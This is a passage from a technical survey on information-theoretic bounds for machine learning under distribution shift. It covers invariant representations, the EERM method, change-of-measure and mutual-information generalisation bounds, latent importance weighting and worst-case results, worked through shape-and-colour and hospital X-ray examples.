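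The factor ρ is 1 for the shape-only encoder, since shape is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in every environment. If the shape were instead 1 in 10% of training inputs and 90% of test inputs, ρ would be 9. Suppose the label still equals the shape 75% of the time, and the classifier predicts the correct probabilities when the shape is 0. When the shape is 1, it gives the matching label a probability of 60% instead of 75%, which is an error of 0.050 nats. The latent error is then 0.005 nats in training and 0.045 nats at test. The test error is exactly nine times the training error because the classifier errs only when the shape is 1, where the ratio of test to training probability is largest.

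If a value of z occurs at test but never in training, ρ is infinite. The training data contain no information about the labels at that value, so the condition that both environments have the same label distribution is meaningless there. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* proves that if test inputs fall outside the range of the training data, the average training label probability over the test inputs can take any value. This result applies to representations as well as raw inputs, so an encoder can fail in this way even when the representation looks perfectly invariant on the training data.

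Making a representation invariant doesn't make ρ small, and can even prevent it from being small. An appendix by Federici and colleagues contains the identity

I(y;e|z) + I(z;e) = I(y;e) + I(z;e|y)

so an invariant z must satisfy I(z;e) ≥ I(y;e). In the equal mix of X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, I(y;e) is 0.113 nats, so an invariant representation would have to retain at least that much information about the hospital. If a given z implies the same chance of pneumonia at both hospitals, Mount Sinai must have more patients with high-risk values of z, because it has more pneumonia. For a model trained at NIH and used at Mount Sinai, ρ would be at least 34.2/1.2, or about 28. Removing all traces of the hospital from z would destroy the invariance.

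### The same bound for squared loss

*Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026) proves a version of the density-ratio bound for numerical predictions. The variable to predict, called the target, is included in the training data but missing from all the test data. The encoder sees only the target's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Given the blanket, the target is independent of everything else. Javidian assumes that the target's distribution given the blanket is the same in training and at test, which makes the blanket an invariant representation.

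Let g* be the best prediction from the blanket, and let a model's excess risk be its mean squared error minus that of g*. Then

test excess risk ≤ ρ × training excess risk

The proof is the same as for KL divergence. The excess risk is the average of (g − g*)² over inputs, and moving from training to test inputs multiplies this average by at most ρ. In general, the excess risk is the same on training and test data only when the blanket variables have the same distribution in both, as Javidian's Corollary 1 shows, although elsewhere he describes it as transferring "verbatim" to the test data.

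For Gaussian variables, ρ is infinite if the variance is larger at test than in training, or if the variance is equal but the mean differs. One of Javidian's experiments changes a genetic variable's mean from 0.76 to 1.5 and its standard deviation from 0.97 to 2.0. Such a change to a blanket variable would make the bound infinite, but the actual error could still be modest because a correct linear model remains correct far from its training data.

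Squared loss is also less sensitive to small violations of invariance. Javidian's Corollary 2 implies that, for a model that learned the training averages exactly, the excess risk at test is the mean squared change in those averages. Suppose all training labels at some z are 0 and 1% of test labels there are 1. The squared change at that z is 0.0001. A classifier that learned the training labels exactly gives label 1 a probability of zero there, so its KL error is infinite.

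### EERM and the requirement of equal information loss

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, use Propositions 2 and 3 to justify a training method, Explore-to-Extrapolate Risk Minimization (EERM). The task is to label each node of a graph from its neighbourhood, for example to find the subject of a paper in a citation network. EERM minimises

variance of the risk across environments + β × average risk

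where the risk is the model's average loss in one environment and β sets the balance. Researchers often have only one training graph, and therefore one environment. EERM creates more by adding and deleting edges. The components that edit the graph learn to make the variance as large as possible, while the predictor learns to minimise the whole expression.

Theorem 1 of the paper connects the two terms to the representation. Lowering the average risk pushes I(y;z) up, and lowering the variance is supposed to push I(y;e|z) down. Theorem 3 then concludes that minimising the expression on training data lowers an upper bound on the test error, on the condition that

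I_test(x;y|z) = I_train(x;y|z)

The proof needs this condition because training can reduce the information loss only in the training environments. The argument requires only that the test loss be no larger than the training loss. The proof has two further gaps. It uses Proposition 3 with the uncorrected constant, and it goes from Jensen–Shannon divergence to KL divergence without bounding the probability ratios.

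An invariant representation can have different losses in training and at test. The shape-only encoder is perfectly invariant, yet it loses 0.208 nats in the pooled training data and 0.286 at test. Its loss also differs between the training environments: 0.286 nats where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 0.147 where it agrees 80% of the time. The loss depends on how informative the discarded colour would have been. At test, colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, which is as informative as 90% agreement, so the test loss equals the loss in the first training environment.

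The condition also fails in the example that Wu and colleagues use to motivate EERM. Reduced to a single node, it has a cause x₁, a label y = x₁ + n₁, and an effect x₂ = y + n₂ + ε. The noises n₁ and n₂ have variance 1, and the variance σ² of ε depends on the environment. If all the variables are Gaussian, an encoder that keeps only x₁ is invariant, and it loses

I(x;y|z) = ½ log(1 + 1/(1 + σ²))

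This is 0.203 nats when σ² = 1 and 0.112 when σ² = 3. A model trained in the noisier environment and tested in the other would have a test loss almost twice its training loss.

Invariance does stabilise the cross-entropy at each z. For a classifier with no latent error, the cross-entropy is H(y|z), and an invariant representation has the same label entropy at each z in every environment. The shape-only model therefore has a cross-entropy of 0.562 nats in all three environments, although its KL error ranges from 0.147 to 0.286. A researcher with an invariant representation could predict the test cross-entropy from training labels and unlabelled test inputs, provided every value of z in the test data also occurs in training.

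### Equal risks do not imply invariance

The variance term in EERM relies on the assumption that a model with equal risks in different environments must be using an invariant representation. A classifier that always predicts a probability of 50% is a counterexample. Its cross-entropy is 0.693 nats in every environment, so the variance is zero whatever the encoder keeps. If the encoder keeps only colour, I(y;e|z) is still 0.289 nats.

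For cross-entropy, the risk in environment e is

risk = H_e(y|z) + D(p_e(y|z)‖q(y|z))

A change in the entropy can cancel a change in the latent error, so equal risks don't require equal label distributions. Conversely, an invariant representation can have unequal risks. Suppose the label is 1 with probability 0.5 at one value of z and 0.99 at another, in every environment. A classifier that predicts these probabilities exactly has a risk of 0.63 nats in an environment where 90% of inputs have the first value, and 0.12 nats where only 10% do. Penalising the variance of the risk across environments would then count against a representation that is exactly invariant.

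The proof of Theorem 1 fails where it bounds I(y;e|z) by the divergence from the classifier's predictions to their average across environments. For the classifier that always answers 50%, this divergence is zero, but I(y;e|z) is positive for the colour-only encoder. A later step equates the mean absolute deviation of the risks with their variance, but for risks of 0.4 and 0.6 these are 0.1 and 0.01. This error is less serious because both quantities reach zero together, but it means the variance cannot be treated as an upper bound on I(y;e|z) in nats.

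Proposition 2 of the same paper has a similar flaw. According to the proposition, the variance of the risks in the one-node example is smallest only when the model predicts y with a weight of 1 on x₁ and 0 on x₂. But if x₁ has the same distribution everywhere, any weight on x₁ gives equal risks as long as the weight on x₂ is zero, so a model that always predicts zero also minimizes the variance.

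The average-risk term in EERM excludes such useless models. In the shape-and-colour example, the risk of any fixed classifier is a linear function of the probability that colour equals the label. If a classifier has the same risk at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, it has the same risk at every probability, including 0.5, where colour carries no information about the label. No classifier can have a risk below 0.562 nats at 0.5, which is the shape-only model's risk. So the shape-only model has the lowest average risk of all models with equal training risks, and EERM's objective selects it as β approaches zero. But this proof needs two real training environments and a shift that continues along the line through them.

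Another way to enforce invariance is to require one shared coding operator to be optimal in every training environment, but this has a similar problem. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) finds that the same operator can meet this requirement even when the relationship between the representation and the label reverses.

### Concept shift forces a choice

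Wu and colleagues note that their equal-loss condition holds once z is sufficient in every environment, since both losses are then zero. Combined with invariance, this would give a test error of zero for a classifier that had learned the training probabilities, provided ρ is finite. But the two properties together are possible only if the relation between inputs and labels never changes. Sufficiency in every environment means that p(y|x,e) = p(y|z,e), and invariance means that p(y|z,e) = p(y|z). Therefore

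p(y|x,e) = p(y|z)

The right side does not depend on the environment, so p(y|x) is the same in every environment where x occurs. There is no concept shift, and any remaining shift is covariate shift.

The chain rule gives a quantitative version. Given z, we expand the information that x and e together provide about the label, in both orders:

I(y;e|z) + I(x;y|z,e) = I(x;y|z) + I(y;e|x)

Here I(x;y|z,e) is the information loss averaged over environments, and I(x;y|z) is the loss in the pooled data, which cannot be negative. It follows that

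I(y;e|z) + I(x;y|z,e) ≥ I(y;e|x)

The latent concept shift and the average information loss add up to at least the concept shift in the inputs. In the shape-and-colour example, with equal weight on all three environments, the concept shift in the inputs is 0.224 nats.

| Encoder keeps | Latent concept shift, I(y;e\|z) | Average information loss, I(x;y\|z,e) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.224 | 0 | 0.224 |
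| Colour only | 0.289 | 0.061 | 0.350 |
| Shape only | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| No features | 0 | 0.370 | 0.370 |

The encoder that keeps both features loses no information but leaves the classifier exposed to the full concept shift. The shape-only encoder removes the concept shift but loses 0.240 nats, close to the minimum loss of 0.224 nats for any invariant representation. The colour-only encoder is neither invariant nor sufficient.

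Javidian's setting avoids the conflict because a Markov blanket is sufficient by definition and he assumes it is invariant. His method therefore addresses covariate shift, even in an example where the shift looks much worse. In that example, a few stable causes determine the target up to noise, and a large block of proxies follows those causes in training but reverses sign at test. Given the causes, the proxies add no information about the target in either environment, so the target's distribution given all the inputs stays the same. At test, a linear encoder restricted to the causes reached an R² of 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the mean. The same kind of encoder with access to all variables reached −15.89.

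Javidian attributes this failure to the encoder's narrow bottleneck, which favours the numerous proxies. But his theorem implies that, with unlimited data, the unrestricted encoder would also use only the causes. More likely, the proxies together nearly reproduce the causes' combined effect, so the two are hard to tell apart in a finite sample. Restricting the encoder also helps with ρ, which is 1 for the causes and infinite for the full input, because the example also shifts the means of some irrelevant variables. An encoder cannot increase ρ, because the ratio at each z is an average of the ratios at the inputs that produce it.

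When there is concept shift, the better property to give up depends on the size of the change. In the one-node example, suppose a model is trained on both x₁ and x₂ with σ² = 1. If σ² rises to 3 at test, its KL error is 0.076 nats, compared with 0.112 for an invariant model that uses only x₁. If σ² rises to 10, its error is 0.591 nats and the invariant model's is 0.044. The invariant model has the lower error once σ² exceeds about 3.4, but a researcher could not find this threshold from the training environment alone.

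## Proof: bounds for models trained on finite samples

The bounds so far assume that we know the training distribution. In practice we have n examples from it and fit the model to them, so the model's loss on those examples is usually lower than on new ones from the same hospitals. A bound for a trained model has to cover two gaps, one between the sample and the training distribution and one between the training and test distributions. More examples shrink the first gap but not the second.

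The bounds in this section limit the change in a model's risk (its average loss). They have no separate term for information loss, because an encoder that discards information that would have helped in training already has a higher training risk.

### The change-of-measure step

Suppose we know how a function f behaves under a distribution Q and want to limit its average under another distribution P. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality does this:

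D(P‖Q) ≥ E_P[f] − log E_Q[exp f]

To prove it, multiply Q by exp f and divide by E_Q[exp f], so that the result is again a probability distribution, G. Then log(G/Q) = f − log E_Q[exp f], and averaging this under P gives

D(P‖Q) − D(P‖G) = E_P[f] − log E_Q[exp f]

D(P‖G) cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

Now let f be λ times a loss that lies between 0 and M. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result on bounded variables, gives

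log E_Q[exp(λ(loss − E_Q[loss]))] ≤ λ²M²/8

Many papers assume only that the loss is σ-subgaussian, which means that the left side is at most λ²σ²/2. A loss between 0 and M meets this condition with σ = M/2. Putting the two inequalities together, for positive λ,

E_P[loss] − E_Q[loss] ≤ D(P‖Q)/λ + λM²/8

The right side is smallest at λ = √(8D(P‖Q))/M, where it equals M√(½ D(P‖Q)). Negative values of λ give the same limit on a fall in the loss. With the test distribution as P and the training distribution as Q, the result is the Pinsker bound:

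|test risk − training risk| ≤ M √(½ KL(p_test(z,y)‖p_train(z,y)))

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Wang and Mao, 2022) proves the subgaussian version, √(2σ² KL). It also shows that for a bounded loss the bound holds with the two distributions in either order, so one can use the smaller divergence.

In the shape-and-colour example, the loss is the error rate, so M = 1. For the model that predicts the label from colour, the KL divergence is 1.399 nats and the bound is 0.836. The error rate actually rises by 0.75, from 15% in training to 90% at test. For the shape-only model, the divergence and the rise are both zero.

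The bound is loose in the colour case because of the subgaussian step. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) avoids that step by reducing both distributions to a single yes-or-no event, here a wrong prediction. This reduction cannot increase the divergence. With a training error of 15% and a divergence of 1.399 nats, the highest possible test error is exactly 90%, whereas the Pinsker bound allows 98.6%. The reduction leaves the divergence unchanged here because the training and test data differ only in how often colour equals the label.

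For KL divergence, this method gives a simpler proof of a known inequality. For several other divergences, including Jensen–Shannon, it improves on the best earlier inequalities. Liu and colleagues also prove that test error ≤ γ × training error + E_γ, where E_γ is the largest amount by which any event's test probability exceeds γ times its training probability. If γ is the largest density ratio ρ of an invariant representation, E_γ is zero.

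### A part for z and a part for the labels

The chain rule splits the divergence in the Pinsker bound:

KL(p_test(z,y)‖p_train(z,y)) = KL(p_test(z)‖p_train(z)) + KL(p_test(y|z)‖p_train(y|z))

The second part is zero if the representation is invariant over a set of environments that includes the test environment. For the colour-only encoder, the first part is zero and the second is 1.399 nats. An encoder that keeps both features has the same total, with 0.294 nats in the first part and 1.105 in the second. Its error rate also rises by 0.75.

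Invariance does not reduce the first part, which can be large. For a model trained at NIH and used at Mount Sinai, the difference in pneumonia rates alone contributes 0.878 nats. No encoder can remove this contribution, because the labels are part of the pair (z,y). The Pinsker bound on the change in error rate is therefore at least 0.66 for every representation. For a model that always answers "no", the error rate rises by 0.33, from 1.2% to 34.2%.

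Estimating the label part of the divergence requires test labels, so some methods substitute the model's own predictions, called pseudo-labels. Wang and Mao point out that this can make the estimate worse, since the divergence becomes infinite if even one pseudo-label distribution gives zero probability to a possible label.

They also prove a bound without the label part, for losses that are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, such as the error rate:

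test risk − training risk ≤ √(2σ² KL(p_test(x)‖p_train(x))) + λ*

Here λ* is the lowest sum of training and test risk that any one model can achieve. The same bound applies to a fixed representation, with z in place of x. For the colour-only encoder the square root is zero, but λ* is 0.95, because reversing the colour rule gives an error rate of 85% in training and 10% in test. This makes the bound looser than the Pinsker bound of 0.836. For the shape-only encoder λ* is 0.5, even though the error rate is the same in training and test. Aligning the distribution of z across environments can therefore make the square root zero and still leave a large λ*, which a researcher cannot compute without test labels.

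### From n examples to the training distribution

Let S be a training set of n independent examples and W the weights that training produces from it. To bound the gap between the loss on S and the training risk, Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, apply the change of measure to the pair (S,W). P is their joint distribution, and Q is the distribution in which they are independent. The divergence between the two is the mutual information I(S;W). Under Q, the average loss over n examples is σ/√n-subgaussian, so

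|E[training risk − loss on S]| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W)/n)

The theorem assumes that the loss is σ-subgaussian for every setting of the weights. The expectation is over training sets and any randomness in training, so the bound applies to the average gap. The bound shrinks as n increases if I(S;W) grows more slowly than n. A model that memorises more of its training data can have a larger gap.

Simeone and Romano (2025) review this family of bounds in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*. They also note that the bounds give no usable measure of uncertainty for an individual input.

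Wu, Manton and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic analysis for transfer learning*, extend the argument to a new test environment. For one training example Z_i, they compare the joint distribution of W and Z_i with a distribution in which W is independent of the example and the example comes from the test environment. The divergence is then I(W;Z_i) + KL(p_train‖p_test). A slightly looser form of their result is

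|E[test risk − loss on S]| ≤ √(2σ² (I(S;W)/n + KL(p_train‖p_test)))

The KL divergence here is between the joint distributions of inputs and labels, with the training distribution first. In the shape-and-colour example, it is 1.550 nats in this order.

In the example, there are 16 possible rules for labeling the four inputs, so I(S;W) is at most log 16 = 2.77 nats. If a researcher fixes the shape-only encoder before seeing the data, only four rules remain, and the limit is log 4 = 1.39 nats.

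| Training examples | Bound on the gap, both features | Bound on the gap, shape only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.888 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 0.881 | 0.026 |
| 10,000 | 0.881 | 0.008 |
| Unlimited | 0.880 | 0 |

With both features, going from 100 examples to an unlimited number lowers the bound by less than 0.01.

In a second example, which can be solved exactly, Wu, Manton and colleagues estimate the mean of a Gaussian with variance σ² by averaging n examples, and measure squared error. If the test mean differs from the training mean by δ, the expected gap is 2σ²/n + δ². They report that their bound approaches δ² as n grows, which would make it tight, but the derivation uses a lower bound on a quantity where it needs an upper bound. With σ = δ = 1, the bound from their general corollary approaches about 1.61 as n grows, while the true gap approaches 1.

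Labelled examples from the test environment reduce the KL term. If training gives them a total weight of α, the KL term appears only in the part of the bound with weight 1 − α. Wu, Manton and colleagues suggest moving α towards 1 as the number of examples grows. An extended version of their paper, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Transfer Learning* (2022), proves that under an extra condition on the loss the sampling part can shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n, though the divergence between environments remains in the bound.

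### When the divergence is infinite

KL(p_train‖p_test) is infinite if the training data include something that cannot occur at test. According to the 2020 paper, this happens whenever the input determines the label. That is too broad, because if the same rule determines the label in both environments, the divergence equals the divergence between the input distributions, which can be finite. It is infinite if the training and test environments have different rules that disagree on an input that occurs in training.

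*Information-Theoretic Bounds on Transfer Generalization Gap Based on Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2020) replaces KL divergence with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is always finite. Total variation distance also gives a finite bound, since the change in risk is at most M times that distance. Suppose 1% of test X-rays come from a type of scanner that the training hospitals never used, and the rest follow the training distribution. KL(p_test‖p_train) is infinite, but the total variation distance is 0.01, so the error rate can rise by at most one percentage point.

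### Adding unlabelled test inputs

Wang and Mao also bound the gap for a model trained on n labelled examples and m unlabelled inputs from the test environment. Their bound has two terms. The first depends on how much information the weights contain about each labelled example, given one of the unlabelled inputs, and it shrinks as both samples grow. The second is √(2σ² KL(p_train‖p_test)), which stays the same regardless of sample size.

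A finite sample also weakens the link between low cross-entropy and low information loss in training, because a large network can lower its loss by memorising individual labels. Wang and Mao write the expected loss on a training example as

H(y|z) + KL divergence from the true labels to the predictions − I(W;y|z)

The last term measures how much the weights have memorised about that example's label. (The KL term conditions the true labels on both the weights and z.) When the last term is large, the loss can be near zero even though the encoder has discarded useful information. Aligning the distribution of z is then riskier, because the usual argument for it assumes that the encoder is sufficient in training.

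The analysis suggests penalising large gradients to limit how much the weights depend on the training examples. In one experiment, models trained on upright handwritten digits were tested on digits rotated by 15 to 75 degrees. Average accuracy was 58.4% with ordinary training, 86.4% with KL alignment of the representations, and 91.2% with both alignment and the gradient penalty. The models were selected using validation data from the test environment, which would not be possible in a new hospital without labels.

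### Another quantity with the same name

In much of this literature, "conditional mutual information" measures how well someone could tell from a trained model which examples in a larger pool it was trained on, and does not mean I(x;y|z).

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, define it as follows. Draw 2n examples and arrange them in n pairs. For each pair, toss a fair coin to decide which example goes into the training set. Then train the model on the n chosen examples. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is the information that the model provides about the coin tosses to someone who can see the whole pool:

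CMI = I(W; coin tosses | pool)

Each toss has an entropy of log 2, so CMI is at most n log 2, whereas I(S;W) can be infinite. For example, if training averages n Gaussian examples, I(S;W) is infinite because the average is a real number that the data determine exactly. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, also avoid this problem by using the information between the weights and one example at a time. For the Gaussian average, this is ½ log(n/(n − 1)), or 0.005 nats when n = 100.

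For a loss between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that

|E[training risk − loss on S]| ≤ √(2 CMI/n)

The bound is informative when CMI is below n/2 nats. If a model reveals k of its training examples and nothing about the others, its CMI is k log 2, so for fixed k the bound shrinks as n grows.

I(x;y|z) and CMI can move in opposite directions. A network that keeps the whole input and memorises every example has I(x;y|z) = 0 but the largest possible CMI. A shape-only model fitted to a million examples has a CMI of at most log 4, which is negligible per example, but it loses 0.286 nats of label information at test. CMI alone also gives no information about error in a new environment, since all 2n examples come from one distribution.

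### Learning from many tasks

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, applies both kinds of training bound to systems that learn from many tasks to adapt quickly to new ones. With n tasks and m examples per task, the bound has two sampling terms and a mismatch term, √(2σ² KL). The KL divergence is between the data distributions of a training task and a test task, so the mismatch term does not shrink as n or m grows.

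In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions and collects rewards, and a small change in the environment can affect every step. Liu bounds the divergence between two environments by the divergence of their starting states plus, for each step, the largest divergence in the environment's responses and rewards. Suppose the per-step divergence is 0.001 nats over 100 steps, rewards are between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The total discounted reward is then at most 10, and the mismatch term is about 4.5.

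If the test tasks are a subset of the training tasks, Liu replaces the mismatch term with a conditional mutual information (CMI) bound. This version bounds only how much performance on the test tasks depends on which of two datasets the system trained on. It can also become looser when researchers add many training tasks unrelated to the test tasks.

### Environments as random draws

Dong and colleagues treat the environments themselves as a sample. They assume that training and test environments come from the same distribution over environments and that the test environments are independent of the training ones. The average risk is then the risk over all environments that could occur. For a fixed classifier and a σ-subgaussian loss, they prove

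Prob(|test risk − average risk| ≥ ε) ≤ (σ/ε) √(2 I(zy;e))

The change-of-measure step uses a KL divergence to bound the difference between each environment's risk and the average risk. Averaging these divergences over environments gives I(zy;e), which bounds the average difference. Markov's inequality then bounds the probability that the difference is large.

Suppose the three environments in the shape-and-colour example are equally likely. I(zy;e) is zero for the shape-only encoder, so its risk never changes. For the colour-only encoder, I(zy;e) is 0.289 nats, and the model's error rates are 10%, 20% and 90%, which average 40%. The probability that an environment's error rate differs from this average by at least 0.5 is 1/3, and the bound on it is 0.76. But if I(zy;e) were computed from the two training environments alone, it would be 0.010 nats and the bound would be 0.14, which is below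 the true probability. Treating environments as random draws therefore doesn't help much when the sample contains only two of them.

Dong and colleagues bound the gap between the risk in the training environments and the average risk using two terms. The first depends on I(W;e_i), the information the weights contain about each training environment, which is small if no single environment influences the weights much. When the environments are independent, this term shrinks as their number grows, provided the total information grows more slowly. More examples from the same few hospitals do not add environments. The second term is the average difference between one environment's risk and the overall average, and it remains even with unlimited training environments.

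The paper shows that I(W;e_i) is at most the information about the environment that the gradients reveal, summed over training steps. This is a reason to make the gradients from different environments similar. To justify aligning the representations as well, it proves a second bound for losses between 0 and M that obey the triangle inequality and symmetry:

Prob(test risk − average risk ≥ ε) ≤ (M/(ε√2)) √I(z;e) + 2L*/ε

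L* is the lowest average risk that any single classifier on z can achieve. The paper describes it as a measure of label noise, but it also includes concept shift. For the colour-only encoder, I(z;e) is zero and L* is 0.4. A classifier that could change its rule in each environment would have an average error of 0.133, so two-thirds of L* comes from changes in the relationship between colour and label across environments. For ε = 0.5, the upper bound on the probability is 1.6, which is uninformative because probabilities never exceed 1.

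### Importance weighting in the latent space

If there is only covariate shift, importance weighting can correct for it. This method multiplies the loss on each training example by p_test(x)/p_train(x), so that the weighted training risk equals the test risk. The ratio is hard to estimate when x has many dimensions.

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratio for z instead. The method learns an encoder from labelled training data, trains a second model to distinguish training inputs from test inputs by their representations, and converts the second model's output into weights for fitting the classifier. Each stage uses separate data, so the later stages can treat the encoder as fixed.

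They assume that the label distribution given the input never changes, that the density ratio has positive upper and lower limits, and that the learned representation is sufficient in training. If the functions to be estimated also have smoothness β, the expected excess risk, which is the test risk above the lowest possible, is at most of order

n^(−β/(2β+d)) + m^(−β/(2β+d))

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the dimension of z, n is the number of examples used to fit the classifier, and m is the number used to estimate the weights. Without a representation, the dimension p of the input replaces d in both terms. With β = 2, d = 5 and p = 100, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data with the representation and about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times as much without it. Across six synthetic and real datasets, the method had the highest mean accuracy of the four variants that Jiao and colleagues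 compared.

Unlike the KL terms above, both terms go to zero, because the weights correct for the shift in z. If the encoder is not sufficient, the general bound has another term proportional to the average difference between the training and test label probabilities given z, and no amount of data removes it. In the two-coin case from the first section, an encoder that keeps only coin a gives a difference of 0.8. The frequencies of a are the same in training and at test, so all the latent weights equal 1 and have no effect.

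Weights on the full input would correct this error. They multiply the loss by 9 when coin b is 1 and by 1/9 when it is 0, so the classifier learns that the label matches a only 10% of the time, as it does at test time. Under covariate shift, weights on the input are valid for any encoder. Weights on z are easier to estimate, but they are valid only if the encoder has kept the right information.

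## Counterexamples: what cannot be guaranteed when environments change arbitrarily

The earlier bounds all depend on how much the distribution changes between environments, which training data alone cannot limit. *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* (Sutter, Krause and Kuhn, 2021) calls learning under an arbitrary and unknown shift "hopeless", and Wu and colleagues call it impossible without prior knowledge or structural assumptions. We can calculate the worst-case error and how much it falls if one part of the distribution stays fixed.

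### When any input can have any label

Suppose there are K labels and a new environment may attach any of them to any input. For any model q, the K predicted probabilities at an input add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/K. One possible environment always assigns the label with the smallest predicted probability. It has no label noise, so the model's error there is the average of −log q at the assigned label, which is at least log K.

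A model that ignores the input and gives every label probability 1/K has an error of log K − H(y|x), which never exceeds log K. Any other model has an error above log K in some environment, so the lowest possible worst-case error is log K, or 0.693 nats for two labels and 2.303 for ten digits. In the shape-and-colour example, the model that uses both features gives probability 0.944 to the label that shape and colour agree on. If shape and colour always agree but the true label is always the other one, the model's error is 2.89 nats.

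Averaging over environments instead of considering the worst one doesn't help. If all labellings of the inputs are equally likely, the average error at an input is log K plus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's prediction. This is never less than log K, the error from giving every label equal probability.

### Fixing the label distribution given z

Now suppose that p(y|z) is the same in every environment, while everything else can vary, including how the rest of the input relates to the label. Call the model that predicts exactly p(y|z) the invariant predictor. Its latent error is zero, so with a deterministic encoder its error in environment e is

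I_e(x;y|z) = H_e(y|z) − H_e(y|x) ≤ H_e(y|z)

The two sides are equal when the full input determines the label. Changing the frequencies of z can change H_e(y|z), but cannot raise it above the largest label entropy at any single z. In the example, the label entropy is 0.562 nats at both shapes, so the shape-only model's error is at most 0.562 nats in every such environment.

The model's KL error reaches this maximum when the colour always equals the label, and also when it never does. The error is zero when colour and label agree half the time. The model is right on 75% of examples in all three cases. Its KL error is highest in the first two because colour determines the label there, so a model that used the relation between them in that environment would make no mistakes.

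### Why no other model has a better worst case

While the relation between shape and label holds, the shape-only model's cross-entropy stays at 0.562 nats. That of the model using both features ranges from 0.149 nats, when colour always equals the label, to 1.518 nats, when it never does. No model's cross-entropy is guaranteed to be below 0.562 nats, because that is the lowest possible value when colour is an independent coin toss.

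Theorem 2 of Wu and colleagues generalises this argument, following a proof in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021). Let r be the part of the input that z leaves out. For any environment e, construct a second environment e′ with

p_e′(y,z,r) = p_e(y,z) p_e′(r)

In e′, r is independent of both z and the label. With r fixed at any value, a model predicts from z alone, and no prediction from z has a lower cross-entropy than p(y|z). So every model's cross-entropy in e′ is at least as high as the invariant predictor's in e. Since this holds for every e, no model has a lower worst-case cross-entropy than the invariant predictor.

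The proof works only if e′ is an environment that can occur. Wu and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the relation between r and the label can change arbitrarily. If colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of examples in every environment, a model that used colour would always beat the shape-only model.

Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) prove in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* that a weaker assumption is enough. Their controllability condition requires that for every environment there is another that affects z in the same way, but where the rest of the input adds no information about the label once z is known. They illustrate this with a photograph of a dog on grass. A photographer could recreate the wind and light in a studio and photograph the same dog in front of a green screen, so that the background gives no clue about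 which animal is in the picture.

The condition fails if every possible photograph shows an animal in its natural habitat, because the background is then always informative and a model that ignores it is no longer optimal. The set of environments can also be too large. If it includes complete darkness, every photograph taken there is black, and the animal's appearance no longer has a fixed relation to the label.

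Since even a constant representation is invariant, Koyama and Yamaguchi choose the invariant representation with the largest I(y;z), which gives the maximal invariant predictor. They prove that this predictor has the best worst-case performance if some invariant representation satisfies the controllability condition and all invariant representations are functions of a single one. The second requirement can fail, for example, when two features each agree with the label 75% of the time in every environment but the relation between the features varies, because each feature is then invariant on its own but the pair is not.

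### Worst-case loss and worst-case KL error

These theorems concern cross-entropy. Koyama and Yamaguchi's result also covers KL divergence, but they measure it from the observed label to the prediction, which is the same as cross-entropy. The out-of-distribution error is cross-entropy minus H_e(y|x), which varies between environments, so the best model can differ between the two measures.

If colour can agree with the label anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, the shape-only model is optimal by both measures. At the two extremes the input determines the label, so the KL error equals the cross-entropy. For any model, the average of these two errors equals its cross-entropy when colour agrees with the label half the time. That cross-entropy is at least 0.562 nats, so at least one of the two errors is also at least 0.562 nats.

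The answer changes if agreement can only range from 50% to 100%. We can compare the shape-only model with a two-feature model fitted to the second training environment, where agreement is 80%.

| Model | Worst cross-entropy | Worst KL error |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Both features, fitted at 80% agreement | 0.738 | 0.200 |

The shape-only model has the lower guaranteed loss. The other model's loss is never more than 0.200 nats above that of the best possible model in its environment. A hospital that needs a minimum standard of accuracy would want the shape-only model, and one that wants to avoid wasting useful information would want the other.

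### Values of z that never occur in training

Suppose 10% of test inputs have values of z that never occur in training, so their label distribution is unknown. If the model predicts 50% for each of two labels there, those inputs add at most 0.069 nats to its error. If it predicts one label with 99.9% confidence and is always wrong, they add 0.691 nats.

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) show in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* that this problem remains even when the correct prediction for each input never changes. They imagine a researcher who has unlimited data from one environment and picks a model with the lowest possible risk there. Because several models may tie, they score a representation z by the risk of the worst of these models in a new environment, averaged over pairs of environments. A representation is optimal by this score if and only if it permits the lowest possible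 average risk across environments and z takes the same set of values in each of them, though the frequencies of those values can differ.

A researcher who knows nothing about the test environment cannot check the second condition. Ruan and colleagues prove that in this case no learned representation is uniformly better than a constant one. Outside the range of the training inputs, for every test environment where the learned representation does better, there are many where it does worse.

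Their remedy is to learn about other environments from unlabelled data, particularly captioned images. A sketch and a photograph of a dog often have similar captions, so an encoder that keeps only the caption's information will tend to give them the same z. They suggest this is one reason that CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image–text pairs, is robust. Some captions still reveal the environment through words like "sketch", and captions help only if they preserve the information needed for the task.

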